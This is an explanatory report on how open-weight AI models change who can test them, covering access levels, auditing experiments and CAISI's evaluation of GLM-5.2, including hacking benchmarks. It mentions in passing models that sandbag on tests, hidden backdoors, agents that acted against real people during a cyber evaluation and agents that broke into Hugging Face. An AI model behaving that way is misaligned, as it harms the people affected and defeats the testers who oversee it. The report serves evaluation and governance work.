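# Open-weight frontier models and who can test them: what changes for AI governance by small groups and by the United Nations

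## Open-weight models and the bodies that want to test AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its files so that anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. Most well-known chatbots use closed models, which means the company keeps the files and customers reach the model over the internet. Since early 2025, a number of developers, many of them Chinese, have published highly capable open-weight models. By November 2025, these trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

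The releases matter to the dispute over who should govern advanced AI. Governments want to know whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. Testing a closed model thoroughly requires the developer's permission, which few governments have, but anyone may test an open-weight model without it. If small groups of states deserve a leading role partly because companies let them test their models, then a model that anyone can download weakens their case and perhaps strengthens the case for the United Nations.

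### What a developer publishes

A language model is a long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers in that calculation that the model learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, described in Willison's *Qwen3.5* (2026), has 397 billion parameters and takes up 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. It fits on an ordinary external hard drive, though running it takes far more hardware. Developers typically post such files on Hugging Face, a public repository that hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

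The weights are only part of what goes into a model. Training data and training code usually stay with the developer, which is why "open source" is mostly the wrong name for these releases, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and the developer Z.AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body described below, sorts models into four kinds:

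| | Proprietary (closed) | Open-weight | Open-source | Open development (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is open | Nothing substantial | The final weights; others can adapt the model but not reproduce it | The weights and some of what it takes to reproduce them, such as training data | The whole process of development |
| Control by third parties | None | Medium | Medium to high | Maximum |
| Developer's ability to limit misuse | Maximum, but currently insufficient | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |

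The bottom row changes only between the first and second columns. From the second column on, the developer has lost control of the model, no matter what else it publishes.

Real releases do not fit neatly into the four columns. The OECD post *AI openness* treats openness as a spectrum, since a developer can release or withhold the code, documentation and data separately, and can attach a licence that limits what downloaders may do. By the OECD's count, more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 had open weights.

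A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but as Tse and colleagues note, it cannot make the model closed again. In December 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2025) offered its V3.2-Speciale model through a hosted service and linked to the weights on Hugging Face in the same announcement. The service was due to expire after two weeks, on 15 December, but anyone who downloaded the weights can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later.

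Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and these model-level safeguards are part of the weights. The filters and monitoring that a developer runs around a hosted service are system-level safeguards, which are not included when somebody downloads the model. A test of the hosted product and a test of the downloaded files can therefore give different results for the "same" model.

### What governments want to find out

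A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help cause serious harm. The tester sets tasks that an attacker would need done, such as finding a usable flaw in a piece of software, and scores how far the model gets. The standard subjects are cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek added harmful manipulation and loss of human control in a policy summary posted on 3 December 2026. Under that policy, it tests every model it plans to release openly, and runs the tests without the safeguards of its hosted service. The Chinese news site 观察者网 found, in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), that the company had taken the summary down by the next day.

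A government may care about a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. In an account of the same policy, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that is able to deceive people and one that is also inclined to. A capability evaluation tests for the ability, which is often the more pressing concern for misuse because the inclination comes from the human user.

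Developers already run such tests, and some publish the results. But the UN Panel objects that companies largely design the tests by which the public judges them, and that government experts mostly see only the data developers choose to share. It compares AI unfavourably with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine. Several leading developers now hold back models that cross a risk threshold, but they set the thresholds themselves, and no outside body verifies them. A government that runs its own evaluation gets a result that does not depend on the company's goodwill, and may get it early enough to warn hospitals or grid operators.

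The quality of that result depends on the tester's access. Black-box access lets the tester see only the model's inputs and outputs, which is roughly what any paying customer gets. White-box access also lets the tester inspect and alter the model's internals. Pre-release access is permission to test a model before the public can use it. For a closed model, only the developer can grant white-box or pre-release access. A body's access advantage is whatever it can test or learn because a developer or government lets it in while keeping others out. The answer to the dispute over venues depends on how much of that advantage is left.

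### Clubs and universal venues

A club venue is a governance body with selected members, such as the G7. The club whose work is closest to testing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists its ten members as the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Kenya is the only African member, and there are none from Latin America. China, where most of the models listed below come from, is not a member. The members share methods for measuring what advanced AI can do, and the United Kingdom coordinates the network.

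National institutes do much of the practical work. The two that matter most here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI now spells its name CAISSI on its website because the US government has adopted the term "super intelligence".

Bilateral testing agreements involve even fewer parties. Some are between two governments, such as the one the United States and the United Kingdom signed in April 2024 to develop tests together. Others are between a government and a company. NIST announced in August 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US institute, CAISI's predecessor, access to major new models before and after release. Agreements with companies give a government a direct access advantage, since a state without such an agreement has to wait for the release.

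The United Nations has set up two universal venues for AI, meaning venues open to all states. One is the scientific panel already mentioned, which the General Assembly established in 2025 by resolution 79/325. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Two are from the United States and two are from China. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are co-chairs. The Panel assesses evidence but does not test AI systems itself. Its scientific mandate is to document evidence, agreement and disagreement, and to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

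The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where states talk to one another. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, with the Panel's next annual report as its scientific basis.

The UN's obvious attraction is its broad membership. The UN Panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development body, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. But the UN may lack the capacity to test AI, since the Panel's report also finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

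### What anyone can download

A "frontier model" is a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The term is ambiguous because companies hold some models back. The public frontier consists of models that customers can use, while the unreleased frontier consists of models that only the developer and its invited testers can see. The releases below are near the public frontier. The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one.

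DeepSeek's release log supplies the dates for that company's models.

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning.
- August 2025: OpenAI, long a defender of closed models, announced its open-weight GPT-OSS family, an event that *AI openness* treats as a marked change of course.
- 1 December 2025: DeepSeek released V3.2, with weights on Hugging Face.
- February 2026: Alibaba released the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that Willison described.
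- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek previewed V4. The general release of V4-Pro followed on 13 August.
- 2026: Z.AI, a company with roots in Tsinghua University, released GLM-5.2.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3, as reported by Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.
- August 2026: Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters.
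- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. An update followed on 17 October, and Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, included it in their survey of new open models.
- Early November 2026: Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). On its Kimi blog Moonshot presents it as the company's most capable open-weight model.
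- Early December 2026: Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Alibaba's Qwen family includes both open and closed models. Alibaba released two Qwen3.5 models in February, one open and one proprietary. Qwen3.8-Max was the first model in the top "Max" tier that anyone could download. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that the downloadable version handles only text, while the hosted one also takes images. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max also carries licence restrictions that the smaller Qwen3.8-27B does not.

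Alibaba then changed direction and kept the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched the model on 16 November 2026, as reported by Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The Qwen4 model it released with open weights in December is far smaller, with 35 billion parameters against 2.4 trillion. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) gives its licence as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially. The August model is therefore still the largest Qwen that an outside government can run on its own machines.

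Even a fully open release can come in stages. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps before it posted the weights, and Alibaba did much the same with Qwen3.8-Max. Until the developer posts the weights, testers have only the kind of access they would have to a closed model.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that open weights undercut the case for clubs is a chain, and it can fail at any link.

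1. **Leading models are downloadable.** Some of the most capable models are available to anyone as files. How much hangs on "leading" depends on the capability lag: see "How far open models trail closed ones, and what privileged testers see first". The premise also has to stay true, on which see "Whether weights will keep being released".

2. **Whoever can download a model can test it.** Tse and colleagues list a wider pool of evaluators among the benefits of open weights, and count regulators, civil society and researchers in it. The premise covers three separate matters: what the files reveal ("What a tester can learn from downloaded weights"), how a test works in practice ("How a government tests a downloaded model") and who has the staff and machines for it ("What testing costs and who can do it").

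3. **Clubs drew part of their justification from access that others lacked.** If only a few governments could examine the models, it made sense for those governments to meet, compare results and set the pace for everyone else. The word "part" matters, because a club may have other merits, such as trust among its members or speed. "How far open models trail closed ones, and what privileged testers see first" examines what the access is still worth, and "How the case for clubs and for the United Nations changes" examines how much of the justification ever rested on it.

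4. **So that part of the justification weakens, and secrecy about findings loses its purpose.** The first half concerns venues, and "How the case for clubs and for the United Nations changes" takes it up. The second half is a separate inference about information, which "What can still be kept confidential" examines.

The step to secrecy is the least obvious of these. Suppose a club's testers find that a model gives real help with attacks on water systems. If the model is closed, keeping quiet denies the finding to attackers and to other governments. But if the weights are public, a ministry in Brasília or a criminal group with enough computing power can run a similar test and reach the same result. On this reasoning, silence then protects nobody, and it leaves states outside the club to defend themselves against a danger the members already know about.

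## What a tester can learn from downloaded weights

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model can do more with it than developers of closed models have let almost any outside tester do with theirs. But the open model's developer may tell the ministry almost nothing about how the model was made. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a scale that separately describes what a tester can do with the model, what the developer discloses about it, and how much time the tester has.

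### Three levels of access

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information. AL2 adds grey-box access, which lets the tester train the model further and see some of the numbers behind its answers. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information.

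In the table, activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Gradients show how the output would shift if each weight changed slightly.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions saved during training, versions without refusals; the tester can switch filters off | Also further training on the tester's own data, and the probabilities behind each piece of text | Also full view and control of activations and gradients, and direct access to the filters | Everything at AL3 that concerns the released model itself, but no earlier versions and none of the hosted service's filters |
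| Information | Outline of the training data, the service's standing instructions to the model, a list of safeguards, the developer's assurances about its own tests | Also how the developer ran its tests, and the settings it uses | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports | Whatever the developer chose to publish |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days | No limit, counting from release |

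A downloaded model is at or near AL3 in the top row but may fall short of AL1 in the middle row. Under a strict reading, a download may therefore not reach even AL1, but only because each level bundles the dimensions together. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer can offer deep access on one dimension and little on another.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access, the top of the scale, on a closed model. Much of the evidence that such access is useful came from open models. Outside evaluators also had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems.

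A tester with the weights can spend a year on the same model, but that year starts on release day, when everyone else gets the model too. Even an open-weight developer can give favoured testers early access. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

### What the weights allow without anyone's consent

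Someone who has downloaded a model can query it as often as their hardware permits, without the developer seeing the questions. For example, a ministry may want to know whether a model could plan an attack on the national grid. Typing the details into a hosted service would reveal the ministry's worries, and perhaps details of the grid, to a foreign company. Running the model on its own machines avoids this disclosure. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) points out that this privacy depends on whose machines are used, because a tester who rents computing power from a cloud company is again subject to outside oversight.

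Weights also let a tester examine more than the model's answers. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular dangerous sentence. A tester who can only ask questions will probably not see it in several thousand attempts, but one with the weights can calculate its probability directly. The tester can also search the model's activations for internal patterns that accompany, for example, deception. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains some trigger.

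Testers can also train downloaded weights further. A model may fail a dangerous-capability evaluation because it lacks the ability, or because its developer trained it to refuse. Further training on suitable examples helps testers tell which is the case, and gives a more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do. Some closed services sell a limited form of this training, but the developer decides what data to accept and which parts of the process the customer controls.

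Finally, other people can repeat the test. Miller and colleagues note that once a developer withdraws an old version of a closed model, nobody can replicate findings about it. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which studied whether models yield to users' false medical claims, used five open-weight models partly for this reason. The models and the local set-up stayed fixed through 1.2 million trials. The paper points out that a closed service can change without notice and would not have shown the models' complete written reasoning.

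Having the same weights is not quite enough for this, however. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V4-Flash through several hosting companies. On one type of check, the model missed 61 per cent when Baidu hosted it and 42 per cent when Novita did. There were only 50 runs per host, and the checks within a run were not independent, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, a government that wants others to confirm its result should publish its software and settings along with the name of the model. ("How a government tests a downloaded model" describes the set-up CAISI uses.)

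Miller and colleagues compared about 250 publications that needed a model's weights with 137 that used closed models, and sorted the work into eight uses. Five were possible only with weights, including compressing models and combining them. Two more, further training and examining a model's internals, mostly required weights. The eighth, prompting (entering text and reading the output), did not require weights, and researchers with closed models did almost nothing else. The sample ends in 2024, though, and most of its open models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least 40 times as large. Its weights allow all the same operations, but a university laboratory may not have the machines to perform them.

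### What stays with the developer

The largest omission is usually the training data. A tester who knows what a model was trained on knows where to look for dangerous knowledge, and can check a developer's claim to have filtered some of it out. Without the data, the tester has to guess at topics and probe them one by one. Developers rarely release much information about the data with the weights. The American company Thinking Machines did publish a document on the training data when it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens (short pieces of text or other media). Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found almost nothing of interest in the document.

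Downloaded weights also lack the model's development history. Developers save copies of a model during training, and a tester with a series of these could see when an ability appeared and whether safety training suppressed it. Developers may also have a version that was never trained to refuse. An outsider can approximate that version through further training, but cannot recover the earlier copies from the final one. A tester can also learn little from a released model's weights about a stronger model that the company keeps private.

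Without the system-level safeguards, a tester cannot judge how well the hosted service protects its users. The tester also lacks the developer's usage records, which could show whether people attempt the misuse that a test finds possible. This disadvantage is limited, though, because the records cover only the developer's own service. As Tse and colleagues stress, the developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies either.

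Some risks have more to do with the company than with any model it has released. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine how a developer uses AI internally, how it protects its information and how it makes safety decisions. They argue that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to customers. A tester can't learn about these company practices from downloaded weights. Information security does matter less for a model with open weights, because anyone can download it without having to steal it.

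Outsiders who want to check a developer's own safety testing also depend on what it shares. In 2025, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could train its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to reach a high level of danger. METR worked from material that OpenAI supplied, including an early draft of the company's paper (METR, 2025). Anyone can now run their own experiments on gpt-oss, but they cannot tell from the weights which experiments OpenAI ran but did not report.

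A tester can read every weight in a model without knowing what most of them do, and a backdoor might go undetected in every test that lacks its trigger. "Whether weights will keep being released" discusses a related concern, raised by the chairs of two US House committees, about behaviour in Chinese models that tests may miss.

### Measuring what access is worth

White-box access is plainly better than black-box access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) set out to measure how much better it is, and whether a tester without it could make up the difference by other means. They cite a recent case in which even invited investigators had limited access. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. They had seven questions, agreed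 in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

The experiments simulate an auditor. Goyal and colleagues train a small neural network, which they call a probe, to do the auditor's job. The probe receives whatever an auditor with certain resources would see and produces a verdict, and the researchers compare the verdict with the right answer, which they already know. They vary three resources:

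- **Access (ℓ).** At ℓ = 0, the probe sees only the model's output. At ℓ = 1, it also sees the raw score or probabilities behind the output. From ℓ = 2, it sees the activations of the model's hidden layers, beginning with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input.
- **Data (*n*).** This is the number of queries the auditor can make, or, for language models, the number of recorded exchanges available.
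- **Compute (*p*).** This is the size of the probe, counted in parameters.

The researchers train probes at every point (ℓ, *n*, *p*) on a grid and record the best performance they can get there, *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*). They then draw contour lines through points with equal performance. If one line passes through both a point with deep access and few queries and a point with shallow access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries without losing performance. A better-designed probe might perform better with the same resources, so *P* is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

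They applied this to three audits:

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the auditor | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
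| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 exchanges per model |
| Probe size, in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The classifiers are tiny networks that take in five numbers and make a yes-or-no prediction. The language models are real open-weight models, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The researchers ran every combination of resources 64 times with different random conditions. Their contour plots show the best of the 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate how well an auditor would usually do.

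For **fairness**, the auditor estimates the gap |E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0]|, where *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction and *A* marks which group a person belongs to. Deeper access reduced the average error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mainly needs more of them.

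**Manipulation.** In this audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the prediction while looking plausible. Detection is scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A probe given only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over the other resources, adding the raw score behind the prediction then raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, plausibly because it retains traces of the input that later layers lose. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved detection little.

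For the language models, Goyal and colleagues used Liars' Bench, a collection of replies labelled as honest or as lies. They trained the probes on cases in which the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Training on 3,000 exchanges instead of 100 added about 0.17 for probes without hidden layers and about 0.06 for probes with them. With 3,000 exchanges, making a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

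On average, thirty times as much data nearly made up for having no access to a model's hidden layers. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 exchanges and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 exchanges and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 exchanges and one hidden layer. The tradeoff differs from model to model. Probes that saw only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was also the only model on which extra data could fully replace the hidden layers.

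Charnock and colleagues concluded that the dimensions of access do not appear to substitute for one another. In practice, the two papers mostly agree. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access can partly compensate for a short test, and the manipulation audit supports their warning that some problems cannot be found from outside, however many queries a tester runs.

The trained lie detectors did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on kinds of lie that were not in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user with harmful intent. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance on one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give. More training data generally made performance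 on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and deeper access also made it worse for some kinds. The researchers suspect that the probes were learning peculiarities of the lies they were trained on.

### From small classifiers to dangerous capabilities

None of these audits tested for dangerous capabilities. A classifier with five inputs contains no knowledge of viruses or power grids, and its error rates don't measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro can attack a network. The reasoning about where the evidence lies may still apply, because a capability test, like the fairness audit, mostly scores outputs, such as whether the model found a working flaw in the software. By analogy, a tester with many queries and a well-built test might lose little by not seeing inside the model, but this is not a measured result.

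It also fails if the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, because its outputs are then misleading. In that case the lie-detection results are more relevant. A detector that scores 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones might give a tester a reason to look harder at some answers, but the tester cannot use it to certify that a model is showing its full ability.

The grid also omits some of the access that weights provide. Its deepest level lets the auditor read activations but not change the model, and Goyal and colleagues leave access to weights and training data for future work. For capability tests, being able to train the model further is probably more important than reading activations, because further training can bring out abilities that the released model does not show. "Compute" in these experiments refers only to the size of the probe, which is tiny, so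 the finding that more compute often helps little has no bearing on how much hardware a ministry needs to run a model with trillions of parameters.

The manipulation audit matters because a closed model's developer could pass false answers to the auditor. Testers who run the downloaded model themselves don't have this problem, one of the three, because they get the model's answers directly. The developer could still have trained the model to behave well under test.

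Whether queries can substitute for access matters more for closed models, because a government without privileged access can still pay for many queries. Those queries would be almost useless for audits like the manipulation one, but for audits like the fairness one they may be nearly as useful as privileged access, which would make club members' advantage there smaller than it seems.

### One download, thousands of versions

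Independent researcher Burak Oktenli defends the US government's decision to leave open-weight models out of a voluntary federal testing scheme in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He argues that once a model is public, people train it further, compress it and connect it to tools, and soon there are thousands of versions. A government test of the original could be obsolete within days, but still give users the impression of official approval.

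People can remove a model's safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* confirms that many modified models with weakened safeguards are already in circulation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluating thousands of models as an unsolved problem, because new ones keep appearing and the more thorough tests are expensive. So if a ministry reports that a model refuses to help with attacks, that result is weak evidence of how an attacker's copy will behave.

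But this is mostly an objection to testing refusals. The original weights never change, so a finding about them remains true of those files. Findings about hosted models are less durable, because a company can alter the model, the filters or the surrounding software at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of any AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds. Oktenli himself suggests that developers publish a hash of each model, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the file is altered. A government could print the hash of the version it tested on the first page of its report, so that anyone could detect a modified copy presented as the one it had examined.

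A tester with the weights can also modify the model. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers assess the range of versions that others might make, rather than a single system. They argue that ordinary questioning gives only a lower bound on the worst a model might do, while testing it after deliberate modification gives a tighter upper estimate. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with other open and closed models (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Overall, it still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company assessed its Inkling model by combining its own tests with those of four outside organisations and a study of the worst abilities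 that further training could bring out. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

A government can run the same kind of study on any open-weight model, whether or not the developer has. If it can estimate what a capable adversary would get out of the original model, it does not have to test every modified version. Such estimates may hold up because, as Casper and colleagues note, models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first and most expensive stage of training. Someone with a modest budget can change how a model behaves far more easily than teach it a new field of science.

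The estimate is still limited by the tester's efforts. Casper and colleagues point out that testers cannot try every possible modification, and that relatively simple changes have sometimes raised a model's performance well above what was advertised. A model that lacks some knowledge may also find it through a search tool. An attacker with better or newer methods could therefore push a model past an estimated maximum that looked safe at release. A sensible tester would date the result, describe how hard it tried, and repeat the test when methods improve or a modified version becomes popular.

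Few developers supply such results themselves. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, for four practices they consider suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none. So for nearly all of these models, a government that wants a full set of such tests will have to run at least some of them itself or find someone else to do it.

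## How a government tests a downloaded model

Outside tests of Chinese models matter partly because the developers publish so few results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to the specific model for 31 of them. Only nine models had such a result by launch day, and the firm found no safety disclosure for 813. The companies may have run tests privately, but a government can't act on unpublished results. The count also gives a minor variant from 2021 the same weight as a current flagship.

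Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and called it the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks. It reported no benchmark results on hacking ability, refusals or resistance to hijacking. CAISI finished its own assessment on 8 July and, according to its summary page (CAISI, 2026), published it on 17 July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) describes the test set-up in enough detail for another government to copy most of it.

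### From download to first score

CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not test the model through Z.AI's hosted service or any other company's, and it warns that tests run through those services may give different results, especially on safeguards.

A developer can store each of a model's weights in 16 bits, or round it to 8 bits to roughly halve the memory the model needs. CAISI ran the 8-bit version because Z.AI appeared to serve customers with it. Rounding can make a model slightly worse, so this choice needed checking later.

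CAISI used the settings Z.AI recommended, including the maximum amount of reasoning before each answer. Small details like these can change a score. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.AI that tells the model how to lay out its answer, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

To check its set-up, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.AI had published scores, one on graduate-level science and one on competition mathematics. It reproduced Z.AI's results, which suggests that it had configured the model correctly and that rounding had done little harm. The check is less reassuring for hacking tests, because Z.AI had published no scores for those and a fault that hardly affects a short answer might matter more over hundreds of steps.

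For longer tasks, the model needs software that runs its commands and returns the output to it. CAISI used Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI has made freely available. CAISI also capped the effort per task, for example at 300 messages in the main hacking test. UK AISI has found that raising such caps changes how capable a model appears, so each score reflects the model's performance under a particular cap.

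The tests can be dangerous to run. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since tightened the security of its testing environment. A ministry that tests a downloaded model has to secure its own testing environment, because no developer can monitor the model or shut it off.

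CAISI finally ran a mix of public and private tests. Anyone can rerun a public test, but a model may have seen the questions in training. CAISI keeps some of its own tests private (see "What can still be kept confidential"). In PortBench, one of these private tests, a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public software test and by 19 on PortBench. Z.AI had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test. Prior exposure to the public questions might explain why GLM-5.2 did relatively worse on the private test, but PortBench also tests a different skill.

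### How GLM-5.2 scored

The table gives CAISI's main capability results in per cent. The figure after each ± is the standard error, and the true value probably lies within about two standard errors of the reported score.

| Test | Public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on a browser component) | Yes | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not available | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
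| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | Yes | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
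| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The models' scores differ widely in the first row but hardly at all in the last. A government that judged GLM-5.2 by its science scores would think it almost level with the best American models and would overestimate how much the model could help an attacker.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, two for reaching the faulty code, three for making it misbehave, and the rest for gaining increasing control, up to running any code the attacker likes. GLM-5.2's score is equivalent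 to between three and four flags per flaw, and Mythos Preview's to about nine.

A program awards the flags and changes its secret values in every round so that a model can't succeed by guessing or copying an address from a published attack. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such fixed addresses in their main runs, and none earned credit for them. But the test covers only flaws that someone has already found and patched, and it doesn't require a model to make a working attack reliable outside the laboratory.

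To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

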